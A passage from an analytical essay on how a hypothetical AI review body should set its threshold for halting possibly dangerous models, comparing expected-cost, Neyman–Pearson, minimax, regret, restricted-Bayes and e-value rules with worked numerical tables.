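The body would halt more than half of all safe models, even though the test tells safe and dangerous models apart reasonably well, because the probability of danger before the test is 1%, ten times the 0.1% at which the body should act. A model is therefore halted unless it scores low enough to bring its probability of danger down tenfold. The 5% cap has a higher expected cost than halting every model, because at this cost ratio 36 misses are far worse than 9,900 false alarms.

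The table also gives the value of the test. Without the test, the best policy would be to halt every model, at an average cost of 0.99. The test cuts this to 0.71, so it is worth running only if it costs less than 0.28 units per model. Using the average of four independent scores per model would cut the average cost to 0.13. The threshold with the lowest average cost would then have a false-alarm rate of about 8% and a hit rate above 99%.

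About 98% of the expected-cost rule's warnings would be false. Whether that is too many depends on the costs. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, apply this point to Aesop's fable, where two of the boy's three cries were false. They think a village that had weighed the cost of responding against the loss of its sheep might have tolerated a share of false warnings as high as 90%. That conclusion assumes the villagers keep responding, and the expected-cost formula makes a similar assumption about the review body.

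The formula also treats the 5,000th false alarm as no worse than the first, which is clearly wrong in some fields. Swets and colleagues discuss technicians who inspect aircraft wings for cracks. Weighing lives against dollars favours a low threshold, but cracks are so rare that even moderate or strict thresholds tend to produce an unworkable number of false positives. The formula accounts for rarity through the base rate, but not for an airline running out of spare planes. If halting half of all models would raise the cost of each halt, the body has to put that higher figure into F and recalculate.

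### What a warning actually averts

The example so far assumes that a hit costs nothing, so halting a dangerous model must remove all of its harm. Halting also costs the developer something, but this hardly matters when a miss is so much worse. If a hit costs 1 unit, like a false alarm, the cost ratio drops from 1,000 to 999.

The threshold also depends heavily on how much harm a warning averts. Suppose that a warning averts only a tenth of the harm, perhaps because other developers soon release similar models. A hit then costs 900 instead of 0, the cost ratio is (1,000 − 900)/1, or 100, and the threshold rises from −0.16 to about 1. The body now halts 16% of safe models instead of 56% and catches 84% of dangerous ones instead of 98%. The potential harm is unchanged, but the body has less reason to accept false alarms because its warnings prevent less of that harm. People who argue for a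 low threshold based only on the size of a catastrophe overlook this effect.

The threshold depends on why warnings avert so little harm. If nine developers in ten ignore a halt, the body prevents only a tenth as much harm, but its false alarms also do only a tenth as much damage. Both parts of the cost ratio fall by the same factor, so the threshold stays at −0.16.

The body could also reduce the harm of a miss before it reviews a model. Qian (2026) recommends both a better detector and a cap on the damage that any one action can do, such as a spending limit, in *Removable Defects*, a preprint on narrow AI systems that must either act on a task or pass it to someone more competent. If a limit on how widely developers may release a new model cut the cost of a miss from 1,000 to 100, with hits costing nothing, the cost ratio would again be 100 and the threshold about 1. The average cost per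 review would be 0.32, compared with 9.3 in the previous case, where the ratio was also 100 because warnings averted so little. The cost ratio is therefore enough to set the threshold but not to determine the average cost.

### The price implied by a cap

Since the expected-cost rule turns a cost ratio into a threshold, anyone can also run it backwards. The implied cost ratio of a threshold is the odds against danger divided by the likelihood ratio at the threshold. For the 5% cap at a base rate of one in 100, this is 99/3.63, or about 27. The cap is the cheapest policy only if a miss is about 27 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the cap is too strict, and if it is ten times as bad, too lenient. The table shows the implied cost ratio for other caps and base rates:

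| Base rate | 5% cap | 1% cap | 0.1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 100 | 27 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 275 | 70 | 15 |

If a legislature keeps the 5% cap on false alarms while danger becomes ten times rarer, it is acting as if each miss had become ten times as bad. Setting a 1% cap when one model in ten is dangerous treats a false alarm as worse than a miss.

Improving the test also changes the implied cost ratio. If the body averages four independent scores and keeps its 5% cap, the likelihood ratio at the threshold drops to 0.24 and the implied cost ratio rises from 27 to about 410, although nobody's view of the harms has changed. If a miss really is 27 times as bad as a false alarm, the body should use the better evidence to reduce both errors, and tighten the cap to 1%. Witt (2019), in *Insights into Criteria for Statistical Significance from Signal Detection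 Analysis*, found a similar pattern for the significance levels that psychologists use. Witt simulated experiments, half of them with a real effect, and measured how close each level came to catching every real effect with no false alarms. With 64 participants per group, a level of 0.10 came closer than 0.005, and the best level depended on the sample size. No single level is best for every amount of evidence, whether judged by expected cost or by Witt's slightly different measure.

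The argument against caps is that they imply relative costs for the two kinds of error even if nobody has stated them. "Any threshold implies some cost-benefit structure", as Swets and colleagues put it, so the people who set one might as well examine it. Scurich makes the same complaint about aviation security, where officials implicitly assume a tolerable trade-off that may neither optimise safety nor be acceptable to everyone affected.

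In the 1980s, manufacturers set the thresholds of HIV blood tests for screening donated blood. Nobody reset them when clinics began using the same tests to diagnose people, although discarding a clean pint of blood is a much smaller mistake than alarming a healthy person. Infection rates ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculate that, if the costs of the errors stayed the same, the best threshold would move from a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the methadone patients. One widely used test had its threshold at a likelihood ratio of 0.40. By the formula above, this threshold minimises expected cost for the donors if a missed infection is about 8,300 times as bad as a false positive, and for the methadone patients if it is about three times as bad. It is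 hard to imagine anyone holding both views, and Swets and colleagues found no published rationale for the thresholds.

A defender of caps can reply that a person may support a constraint without endorsing the trade-off it implies. A legislator who votes for a 5% cap may think the state owes developers protection against arbitrary halts, or may know that the review body has staff to investigate only so many cases. Neither reason involves believing that a miss is 27 times as bad as a false alarm. If the base rate turned out to be one in 1,000, the implied ratio would rise to 275, but the legislator would not have changed her mind about anything.

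Kaivanto discusses an extreme version of this attitude, which economists and psychologists call "protected values". People who hold such values refuse to trade them against other goods at any rate. This refusal violates the continuity axiom of expected-utility theory, which says that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good to them as B. A cap is less absolute, since someone who would accept no false alarms, however many hits they brought, would never let the body warn. Below the limit, the body treats false alarms as if they did no harm, and above it as if no number of hits could justify another one. The figure of 27 applies only at the limit, where relaxing the cap by one point would add about 3.6 points to the hit rate.

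The reply seems right about what the legislator believes, but the cap still has consequences, which are easier to see when one cap covers two kinds of model. Suppose the body reviews 10,000 models of one kind, of which one in 100 is dangerous, and 10,000 of another, of which one in 1,000 is. If it caps the false-alarm rate at 5% for each kind, it expects about 995 false alarms and 70 hits. If it instead raises the rate to 9.4% for the first kind and cuts it to 0.7% for the second, it still expects about 995 false alarms, but 78 hits. The implied cost ratio is then the same for both kinds, so no further swap of this sort can add hits.

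Someone who wanted the cap because staff can handle only 995 false alarms should switch to unequal rates, which catch eight more dangerous models with the same number of false alarms. Someone who thinks each developer has a claim not to face more than a 5% risk of a wrongful halt will refuse to switch, because the gain comes from nearly doubling that risk for developers of the first kind of model. Her position is consistent, but she must be able to defend letting through eight dangerous models that the body could have caught. Calculating the implied trade-off is therefore useful to her, even if she rejects it.

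### The case for stating the costs

Swets and colleagues concede that costs are difficult to estimate and that publishing them leaves a decision-maker open to criticism. No court, they write, has ever put a number on how many safe people a hospital should detain as dangerous to avoid discharging one patient who turns out to be violent. Their main argument for giving a figure anyway is that people can criticise it and so improve it, whereas an appeal to intuition leaves nothing further to discuss. They also point out that, for costs, the formula needs only a ratio, not a separate figure for every outcome, and a person can supply that ratio by saying that a miss is about twice as bad as a false alarm.

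This argument is strong when decision-makers roughly agree on the size of the harms but have never written it down, as with the HIV tests. It is weaker when any figure would be a guess that nobody could check, and Swets and his co-authors accept that people in some fields will continue to leave the costs vague.

Stating the costs also makes it possible to revise the threshold when they change. Qian calls the threshold at which an AI system should stop and ask for help "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". As the potential loss grows, the operator should move the same detector along its ROC curve towards more false alarms, and Qian considers a system badly built if its operator cannot do this. The review body could follow this advice by recalculating its threshold whenever it learned that a new generation of models could do more damage. Under a fixed cap, it would have to ask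 the legislature for a new cap.

The forum post *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off* illustrates expected-cost minimisation with a sprinkler system. Turning the sprinklers on costs T whether or not there is a fire, and a fire that nobody stops costs D. The best threshold depends on the base rate and on D/T. The cost ratio is D/T − 1 because turning the sprinklers on costs T even when there is a fire. The post notes that someone sincerely trying to minimise harm can still choose the wrong threshold by misjudging the relative costs, the base rate, or how the evidence is distributed with and without danger. A person using the formula can test each of these errors separately, as the post does for the base rate.

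### When the base rate is wrong

The post's test case uses two bell curves whose means are two standard deviations apart, the same discriminability as the review body's test. The post compares the best threshold with those chosen after under- or overestimating the odds of danger by a factor of 20, over a wide range of true odds and costs. In this comparison, underestimating the odds can do much more harm than overestimating them, especially when the event is very unlikely but very bad.

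The same pattern holds for the review body. At a base rate of one in 100 and a cost ratio of 1,000, the best threshold has an expected cost of 0.71 per review. If the body underestimates the odds by a factor of 20, it sets the threshold at 1.34 and the expected cost rises to 2.64. If it overestimates them by the same factor, it sets the threshold at −1.65 and the expected cost rises to 0.94. Underestimating is worse because it can raise the expected cost to 10, the cost of never warning, whereas overestimating can raise it only to 0.99, the cost of halting every model.

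This is sometimes a good reason to err on the side of caution, but it depends on the numbers, and the post limits its conclusion to the parameters it tried. Suppose the true base rate is one in 10,000 and the cost ratio is still 1,000. Halting everything now costs more than never warning, about 1 compared with 0.1. The best threshold costs 0.07, underestimating the odds of danger by a factor of 20 costs 0.10, and overestimating them by the same factor costs 0.27. With a test like this one, underestimating is the worse mistake when the cost ratio is higher than the odds against danger, and overestimating is worse when it is lower. A body that doesn't know which of these cases applies cannot use the post's finding to decide which way to err.

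An error of a factor of ten is easy to make about a danger that has seldom or never occurred. For the review body, it moves the threshold by about 1.15 points, more than half the distance between the average safe model and the average dangerous one. The table shows the effect when the true base rate is one in 100 and the cost ratio is 1,000:

| Base rate the body assumes | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Average cost per review |
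|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 1.74 |
| 1 in 100 (correct) | −0.16 | 56% | 98% | 0.71 |
| 1 in 10 | −1.36 | 91% | 99.96% | 0.91 |

Two analysts who put the odds of danger ten times too low and ten times too high would thus halt 16% and 91% of safe models, respectively. Care in the rest of the calculation cannot remove this difference. An error in the cost ratio has the same effect, since the threshold depends only on the odds of danger multiplied by the cost ratio. Someone who thinks danger is ten times rarer but misses are ten times worse will therefore choose almost the same threshold.

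In the table, however, both mistaken thresholds have a much lower expected cost than the 5% cap's 3.66. At a cost ratio of 1,000, a body that keeps to the cap behaves exactly like one that has underestimated the odds of danger 37-fold. The cap does better when the danger is much rarer than the body thinks. If the true base rate is one in 10,000 and the body has set its threshold at −0.16 on the assumption of one in 100, its expected cost is 0.56 per review, compared with 0.09 under the cap. Which rule is safer therefore depends on whether the body is likely to overestimate or underestimate the danger, and by how much.

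Better evidence reduces the damage from these mistakes. With the average of four independent scores, the two errors in the table would raise the average cost from 0.13 to 0.25 and 0.21, so the largest added cost from a tenfold mistake falls from about 1 unit per review to about 0.1. Qian gives a related reason for working on the detector's miss rate instead of the base rate. The expected loss from misses is the base rate multiplied by the miss rate and the size of the loss, and people are most likely to get the base rate wrong when they estimate it from historical records of rare disasters. A body can measure the miss rate on test cases, if it has realistic ones.

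If the body cannot decide between estimates of the base rate, it should use their mean, weighted by how much it believes each one, because the average cost at any given threshold is linear in the base rate. Suppose it thinks that one in 1,000 and one in ten are equally likely to be right. The mean is about one in 20, which is half the higher estimate but about 50 times the lower one, and the threshold falls to about −1, at which the body halts 84% of safe models. Raising the higher estimate would lower the threshold further, while cutting the lower one to one in a million would hardly change it. When the cost of a miss is very large, the threshold therefore depends mostly on the highest estimate that the body takes seriously and on how much weight it gives that estimate.

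## Rules that need fewer numbers

Statisticians have devised rules that work without the base rate, the cost ratio or both, or that limit the damage when one of them is wrong. For the review body, these rules give thresholds ranging from −1.13, at which it acts against 87% of safe models, to 2.5, at which it acts against fewer than 1%.

### Fixing the miss rate

The body can keep the Neyman–Pearson rule but presume danger, so that the limit applies to misses instead of false alarms. Developers who take precautions because they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability start from the same presumption. The lemma also applies here, so the best rule is still a threshold on the likelihood ratio. With a 1% limit on misses, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the average for dangerous models, at −0.33, and the body halts 63% of safe models.

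To set this threshold, the body needs only the limit and the distribution of scores among dangerous models. It needs the distribution among safe models only to predict how many of them it will halt.

The case for presuming danger is Neyman's principle that the strict limit belongs on the more important error. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives a medical example. If a new treatment is worse than the existing one, adopting it shortens patients' lives by two-thirds of a year on average. If it is better, rejecting it loses them four years. A conventional trial has a 5% chance of the first mistake and a 20% chance of the second, so the average loss is about 0.03 years if the new treatment is worse and 0.8 years if it is better. Swapping the two error rates changes these losses to about 0.13 and 0.2 years, which cuts the larger one by three-quarters. *Coping with Inductive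 Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) adds that the convention gives a clinician who cares about patients no reason to accept a much higher probability of one error than of the other. The same is true for a review body that caps false alarms at 5% out of habit.

The weakness of capping the miss rate is that few people have seen how dangerous models' scores are distributed. If developers gamed the test and lowered dangerous models' average score to 1, the miss rate at a threshold of −0.33 would rise from 1% to 9%, and safe models' scores would not reveal the change. An auditor who wanted 95% confidence that the miss rate was below 1% would have to test the body on about 300 dangerous models and see it catch every one.

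The rule also doesn't limit the share of safe models that the body halts. With the average of four independent scores, the same 1% miss rate would require halting 5% of safe models instead of 63%, so developers of safe models would gain a great deal from a better test. Under a cap on false alarms, they would gain nothing from a better test, because the body halts 5% of safe models however good the test is. This is an advantage of fixing the miss rate if developers are best able to improve the tests.

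### Minimax

Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) sets out a general theory of decisions that can do without a base rate. Wald assigned a loss to each combination of decision and true state of the world, and judged a rule by its risk, which is the average loss it produces in a given state plus the cost of gathering the evidence. If we ignore the cost of testing, the review body's rule has one risk if models are safe and another if they are dangerous. The minimax rule makes the larger of the two as small as possible.

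Suppose again that a false alarm costs 1 unit, a miss costs 1,000 and correct decisions cost nothing. The risk is then the false-alarm rate if models are safe, and 1,000 times the miss rate if they are dangerous. Raising the threshold lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. They are equal at a threshold of about −1.13, where the false-alarm rate is 87% and the miss rate is 0.087%. The average cost there is 0.87 per review whatever the base rate, because it is the same for safe and dangerous models. At the expected-cost threshold of −0.16, the average cost would be 0.56 per review if every model were safe and 15.5 if every model were dangerous.

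The minimax rule still implies a base rate. The likelihood ratio at its threshold of −1.13 is 0.014, which is the cutoff the expected-cost rule would use if one model in 15 were dangerous. That is the least favourable base rate, the one at which the best threshold's average cost is highest. *Signal Detection in Ambient Backscatter Systems* (2023), a survey of detection methods for a type of low-power radio, presents minimax in this form, as a likelihood-ratio test whose assumed prior makes the worst case as good as possible. That prior depends on the costs and the test, not on how many models are dangerous. If the body began averaging four scores per model, the implied base rate would rise from one in 15 to about one in four.

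Minimax is most defensible when the threshold might change the base rate. A developer who knows that the body clears any model below a certain score has a reason to submit more of the risky models that would score just below it, so a base rate estimated from past submissions may stop being accurate. The minimax guarantee of 0.87 holds for any mix of models developers submit, as long as the two curves stay the same.

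That guarantee greatly raises the expected cost if the danger is in fact rare. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the expected cost per review is 0.07 with the best threshold and still 0.87 with the minimax threshold. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of statistical decision theory for economists, notes that the worst cases in such proofs are often extreme and implausible in practice. One remedy he mentions is to recompute the worst case after seeing some data, leaving out the possibilities that the data exclude. The review body could do something similar if years of experience showed that far fewer than one model in 15 was dangerous.

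Minimax still needs the cost ratio. The review body halts 68% of safe models if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and 96% if it is 10,000 times as bad. If the harm has no upper bound, the body halts every model. Wald conceded that numerical losses may be difficult to set, and suggested simply sorting decisions into right and wrong instead, with a loss of 0 or 1. He thought this would be enough for many statistical problems. For the review body, it treats a missed catastrophe as no worse than a needless halt, which gives a threshold of 1 and makes both error rates 16%.

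### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage proposed a variant, the minimax-regret rule, in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). The regret of a decision is its cost minus the cost of the best decision in the same state of the world. In each state, a rule's regret is the probability of the wrong decision multiplied by that decision's regret. The minimax-regret rule minimises the larger of these two products. Opocher interprets regret as the compensation a policymaker would have to pay for wrong decisions, so the rule minimises the average payment in the worse state.

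Minimax and minimax regret give the same threshold if a correct decision costs the same in both states. So far, correct silence and a hit have both cost nothing, and both rules give −1.13. The thresholds differ when a warning averts only part of the harm. Suppose a hit costs 900 because other developers soon release similar models. The dangerous state is now the worst case whatever the body does, with a risk of at least 900, and the body can reduce that risk only by missing less often. Under minimax, it therefore halts every model, to avoid at most a tenth of the harm. Minimax regret subtracts the 900 because no decision could have prevented it. The cost ratio is then 100, the threshold is −0.47 and the body halts 68% of safe models. Minimax regret seems clearly better here, and it requires only the cost ratio rather than the four costs used in minimax.

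Minimising the larger regret also gives another way to work out the relative weights implied by a cap on false alarms. For the review body, a 5% cap minimises the larger regret only if a false alarm is about seven times as bad as a miss. Opocher reports a related result by Tetenov for policies whose effect could be of any size, good or bad. A 5% test minimises maximum regret for these policies only if the decision-maker weights the harm of a wrongly adopted policy about 102 times as heavily as the forgone benefit of a wrongly rejected one. A 1% test requires a weight of about 970. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) favours regret over conventional tests partly because regret takes the size of each loss into account.

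Both worst-case rules can require the body to halt a model even when its score is strong evidence that it is safe. Suppose the body chooses a threshold in advance to protect itself against every possible base rate, then sees a model that scores −1. A safe model is 55 times as likely as a dangerous one to get that score. Anyone who put the base rate at one in 100 would now put the probability of danger at about one in 5,400. By that estimate, releasing the model has an expected cost of 0.18 and halting it a cost of 1, yet both rules require a halt.

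*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) found such conflicts in data on a programme that gave people information. In 18 subgroups, the minimax-regret rule withheld the programme although an ordinary test at the 5% or 10% level would have provided it, and a reasonable decision-maker who had seen the data might want to override the rule. (In most disagreements, the test withheld the programme and minimax regret provided it.) A body that expects to override its rule whenever the result looks silly can't claim the rule's guarantee.

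### A best guess with a limit on the worst case

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise between minimax and the expected-cost rule. The decision-maker works out the minimax risk and decides how far above it the worst-case risk may go. Among the rules within this limit, they pick the one with the lowest expected cost under a base rate guessed from experience, which statisticians call the restricted Bayes rule.

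The review body's minimax risk is 0.87 per review. Suppose it is willing to let the worst case reach 5 and guesses that one model in 100 is dangerous. The expected-cost threshold of −0.16 breaks the limit, since it would cost 15.5 per review if every model were dangerous. The body therefore lowers the threshold until that figure reaches 5, which happens at −0.58, with a miss rate of 0.5% and a false-alarm rate of 72%. The table compares the average cost per review of the main rules if the true base rate differs from the guess:

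| Rule | Threshold | 1 in 1,000 dangerous | 1 in 100 dangerous | 1 in 10 dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% cap on false alarms | 1.645 | 0.41 | 3.66 | 36 |
| Expected cost, guessing 1 in 100 | −0.16 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 2.06 |
| 1% cap on misses | −0.33 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.57 |
| Restricted Bayes, worst case of 5 | −0.58 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| Minimax | −1.13 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The restricted Bayes rule suits someone who has an estimate of the base rate but doesn't trust it. If the estimate is right, the limit raises the average cost from 0.71 to 0.76. If danger is ten times more common than estimated, the limit lowers the average cost from 2.06 to 1.15.

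Someone who finds it hard to name a tolerable worst case can get the same rule by stating how much they distrust their best guess. *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026) restates Hodges and Lehmann's result that their rule is equivalent to minimax over a limited set of priors, each of which mixes the best guess with an arbitrary alternative in fixed proportions. For the review body, accepting a worst-case average loss of 5 is equivalent to keeping 98.7% of its belief on the guess of one in 100 and putting 1.3% on the possibility that every model is dangerous. Experts can probably say how much they distrust their own estimate more easily than how large an average loss they could accept in the worst case.

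The rule doesn't reduce the number of inputs, however, because it needs a cost ratio, a guess at the base rate and a limit on the worst case. Hodges and Lehmann expected the guess to come from previous experience, which doesn't exist for a danger that has never occurred. The guess also rarely affects the threshold. When there are only two states of the world, limiting the worst case to 5 at a cost ratio of 1,000 is the same as capping the miss rate at 0.5%. The body would set the threshold at −0.58 whether it guessed one in 100 or one in 1,000, and only a guess above about one in 44 would lower it. In this case, the rule is the same as fixing the miss rate when the guess is low and using the expected-cost rule when it is high.

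### Capping the expected loss when there is no danger

A Neyman–Pearson cap does not account for the loss from each false alarm, and under it the body issues the same warning for a barely sufficient score as for an extreme one. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2024) generalises the rule to fix both problems. It replaces the cap on the probability of a false alarm with a cap, here called the allowance, on the average loss that the decision-maker causes when there is no danger.

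In his example, a government tests whether a vaccine works well enough to justify a campaign. It can do nothing, vaccinate people over 60, vaccinate people over 40 or vaccinate everyone. If the vaccine doesn't work well enough, these actions cost 0, 20, 100 and 500 times the allowance. An ordinary 5% test is the special case where the only alternative to doing nothing costs 20 times the allowance. If the government takes that action in 5% of the cases where the vaccine doesn't work well enough, it loses exactly one allowance on average in those cases.

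Many people would extend the ordinary test by using the p-value, which is the probability of evidence at least as strong as the evidence observed if there is no danger (or, here, if the vaccine doesn't work well enough). They would take the strongest action whose loss, multiplied by the p-value, stays within the allowance. This means vaccinating the over-60s if the p-value is 0.05 or less, the over-40s at 0.01 or less and everyone at 0.002 or less. When the vaccine doesn't work well enough, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average loss is easy to calculate:

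- 4% of the time, the p-value is between 0.01 and 0.05, and the loss is 20. This adds 0.8.
- 0.8% of the time, it is between 0.002 and 0.01, and the loss is 100. This adds another 0.8.
- 0.2% of the time, it is below 0.002, and the loss is 500. This adds 1.

The total is 2.6 times the allowance. Each action would be within the allowance if it were the only one available, but each extra action uses most of the allowance again. Grünwald shows that with enough actions the average loss can grow without limit.

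He gets round this with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the evidence, and it averages at most 1 when there is no danger. It is like the payout on a £1 bet that the model is dangerous, at odds that give the bettor no expected profit if the model is safe. A payout of £20 is hard to explain unless the model is dangerous, because safe models can produce an e-value of 20 or more at most 5% of the time. If they did so more often, those cases alone would push the average above 1.

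The likelihood ratio is an e-value because its average over safe models is 1. Suppose a simpler test has three results. Safe models get "low" 90% of the time, "medium" 9% and "high" 1%, while dangerous models get them 30%, 40% and 30% of the time. The likelihood ratios are 1/3, 40/9 (about 4.4) and 30, so their average over safe models is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.09 × 40/9 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1. The average is always 1 because multiplying each ratio by the safe probability gives the dangerous probability, and the dangerous probabilities sum to 1.

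Grünwald's rule is to take the strongest action whose loss, as a multiple of the allowance, is no larger than the e-value. This keeps the average loss within the allowance when there is no danger, because the e-value then averages at most 1.

Suppose the review body has three possible responses, with Grünwald's losses: extra monitoring (20), release to vetted users only (100) and a halt (500). The likelihood ratio has to reach 20 before the body may take even the mildest step, extra monitoring. That requires a score of about 2.5, which 31% of dangerous models reach.

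| Response | Score needed, p-value rule | Dangerous models reaching it | Score needed, likelihood-ratio rule | Dangerous models reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or stronger | 1.645 | 64% | 2.50 | 31% |
| Vetted users only, or a halt | 2.33 | 37% | 3.30 | 10% |
| Halt | 2.88 | 19% | 4.11 | 2% |

The likelihood-ratio rule loses half the hits, but it is much stricter than it has to be, causing an average loss of only 0.17 allowances per safe model. The body could instead choose an e-value that uses the whole allowance on these three responses, such as one equal to 20 for scores above 1.96, 100 above 2.67, 500 above 3.29 and 0 otherwise. This catches 52% of dangerous models with at least monitoring, 25% with at least a restricted release and 10% with a halt. But this e-value fits only the losses the body planned for. If monitoring turned out to cause a loss of 30 allowances instead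 of 20, a score of 2.5 would no longer justify it, whereas under the likelihood-ratio rule the body would wait for a ratio of 30.

This flexibility is the best argument for e-values because people often choose the options after seeing the evidence. Grünwald imagines an outbreak team that proposes drastic measures only when the data look alarming. In one such case, the p-value rule causes three times the permitted loss, even though the team faces only two options each time. With an e-value, the guarantee holds however the options came about, provided the team fixed the e-value and the allowance before seeing the data. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) makes the same distinction, treating p-values as safe for a choice between two options under fixed losses and e-values as safe in more general settings.

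After seeing a first result, the body may also decide to test again and multiply the e-values, if the two tests' errors are independent. A score of 1.8 has a likelihood ratio of about 5, which isn't enough for any response, but two such scores together give about 24.5, which is enough for monitoring.

The rule needs neither a base rate nor the cost of a miss, but it does need the loss that each response causes when there is no danger. A developer's accountants could supply that kind of figure. If restricting a safe model costs its developer $20 million and a legislature will accept an average wrongful loss of $1 million per safe model reviewed, the restriction costs 20 times the accepted average.

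The allowance is harder to set for a catastrophe than for a vaccine. Grünwald suggests setting it at the cost of doing nothing when one should have acted. In his example, a needless campaign for the over-60s is 20 times as bad as failing to act. For the review body, the allowance would be 1,000 units, while a needless halt costs only 1. The body could then halt every safe model and stay far within its allowance, so the cap would have no effect. Somebody would have to fix a smaller allowance on other grounds, such as what developers can fairly be asked to bear, and that is the same kind of value judgement as choosing α.

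E-value tests also need more data. In one standard problem, Grünwald reports that they need about 1.75 times as much as the best conventional test to detect a real effect 80% of the time, though the gap shrinks if investigators can stop early. The guarantee depends on the safe curve. If safe models' average score drifts from 0 to 0.5, their likelihood ratio averages 2.7 instead of 1, and the body can no longer promise to stay within the allowance.

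Statisticians have also asked why a rule should cap the average loss. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, accept that a decision-maker who wants to choose α after seeing the data must give up a guarantee about error probabilities for one about expected losses. Their theory reduces to the Neyman–Pearson lemma if α is fixed in advance. They note that Bayesian methods allow this later choice without modification, but can't offer a false-alarm guarantee that is independent of the prior.

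Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, calls the earlier arguments for the expected-loss guarantee heuristic and derives the guarantee from three axioms. First, whether a procedure is valid may depend only on how often it leads to each decision. Second, the definition of validity must agree with Neyman and Pearson's when the level is fixed. Third, choosing between valid procedures by coin toss must give a valid procedure, and choosing between invalid ones must give an invalid procedure. P-values fail the third axiom. Koning constructs two invalid p-values, one of which falls to 0.01 or below in 2% of harmless cases, and shows that a coin toss between them yields a valid p-value. Anyone who finds that acceptable has no reason to adopt the axiom, and other researchers have used a different guarantee.

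Two extensions might suit a public body. In *Certified Decisions* (2025), the decision-maker publishes each decision with a bound on its loss calculated from the data, so that a second authority with its own limit can decide whether to adopt it. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) allows several kinds of loss, each with its own budget, and keeps the average loss within every budget whatever the true state. A legislature could use this to set one budget for developers and another for the public, but not every pair of budgets is achievable. Holding both error rates to 5% would require a discriminability of about 3.3, and the review body's test has a discriminability of 2.

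### Graded responses

Most of the review body's trouble comes from having only two options. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* lists this limit among the faults of standard hypothesis testing, since clinicians often have more than two treatments to choose from. Under the expected-cost rule, adding a milder response replaces the single warning threshold with two.

Suppose the body can also restrict a model to vetted users. This costs 0.1 units if the model is safe, a tenth as much as a halt, and it prevents 80% of the harm if the model is dangerous, so that a dangerous model under restriction costs 200 units instead of 1,000. For each step up to a stronger response, the body compares the extra cost if the model is safe with the extra harm averted if it is dangerous. Restricting instead of releasing costs 0.1 more and averts 800, so it is worthwhile at odds of danger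 of 1 to 8,000. Halting instead of restricting costs 0.9 more and averts 200, so it is worthwhile only at odds of about 1 to 222. With one model in 100 dangerous, these odds correspond to scores of −1.20 and 0.60:

| Score | Response | Safe models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.20 | Release | 11.6% | 0.1% |
| −1.20 to 0.60 | Vetted users only | 60.8% | 7.9% |
| Above 0.60 | Halt | 27.6% | 92.0% |

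When a halt was the only action available, the threshold was −0.16. The body now acts on much weaker evidence than before but halts only on stronger evidence. With the same test, base rate and harms, it halts 28% of safe models instead of 56%, and the average cost per review falls from 0.71 to 0.50. But it also releases about 8% of dangerous models under restriction, most of which it would have halted before.

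How far the thresholds move depends on how well the milder response works, which may be as hard to establish as the base rate. If restriction prevented only half the harm, the halting threshold would drop to 0.14 and the body would halt 45% of safe models. A response that prevented no harm would make matters worse, because a body that believed it worked would use it on models it should have halted.

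Asking for more evidence is another intermediate response. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) studies researchers who can adopt a policy, reject it or pay for a follow-up study, and who may regard adopting a harmful policy as worse than rejecting a good one. It proves that the minimax-regret rule in this setting is to collect more data only when the first result falls between a lower and an upper threshold. The review body could likewise rescore only the models whose first scores fall between two thresholds, where a second score is most likely to change its decision.

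## Can the cost of missing an AI catastrophe be quantified?

This is the first question on which supporters and critics of the expected-cost rule disagree. The rule, like most alternatives, needs a cost ratio. Supporters want a rough ratio stated openly, while critics think nobody can supply even a rough one for an AI catastrophe. They conclude that a body claiming to calculate its threshold is really choosing it.

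The dispute matters because the threshold is so sensitive to the figure. The ratio of 1,000 in the running example was arbitrary. With the same test and the same base rate of one in 100, other ratios give these results:

| Cost ratio | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Safe models halted per 10,000 reviews | Dangerous models missed per 10,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 2% | 44% | 158 | 56 |
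| 100 | 0.99 | 16% | 84% | 1,583 | 16 |
| 1,000 | −0.16 | 56% | 98% | 5,565 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | −1.31 | 90% | 99.95% | 8,955 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | −3.61 | 99.98% | almost 100% | 9,898 | almost 0 |

At a ratio of 10 the body halts hardly any safe models, but at a million it releases only about one in 6,500 of them, so the test almost never changes the decision. If the cost of a miss has no upper limit, the threshold falls without limit too. The body then halts every model whatever its score, and nobody has a reason to pay for the test. With any finite cost, however large, some score is still low enough to justify a release.

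### Pricing the loss of everyone

When American agencies weigh the costs of a safety rule, they value each "statistical life" at about $10 million. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to escape a one-in-1,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that price, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be valued at $3.4 quadrillion.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used this price in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) to model how much of its income a country should spend on making extinction less likely. He starts by calculating that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the United States produces per person in a year.

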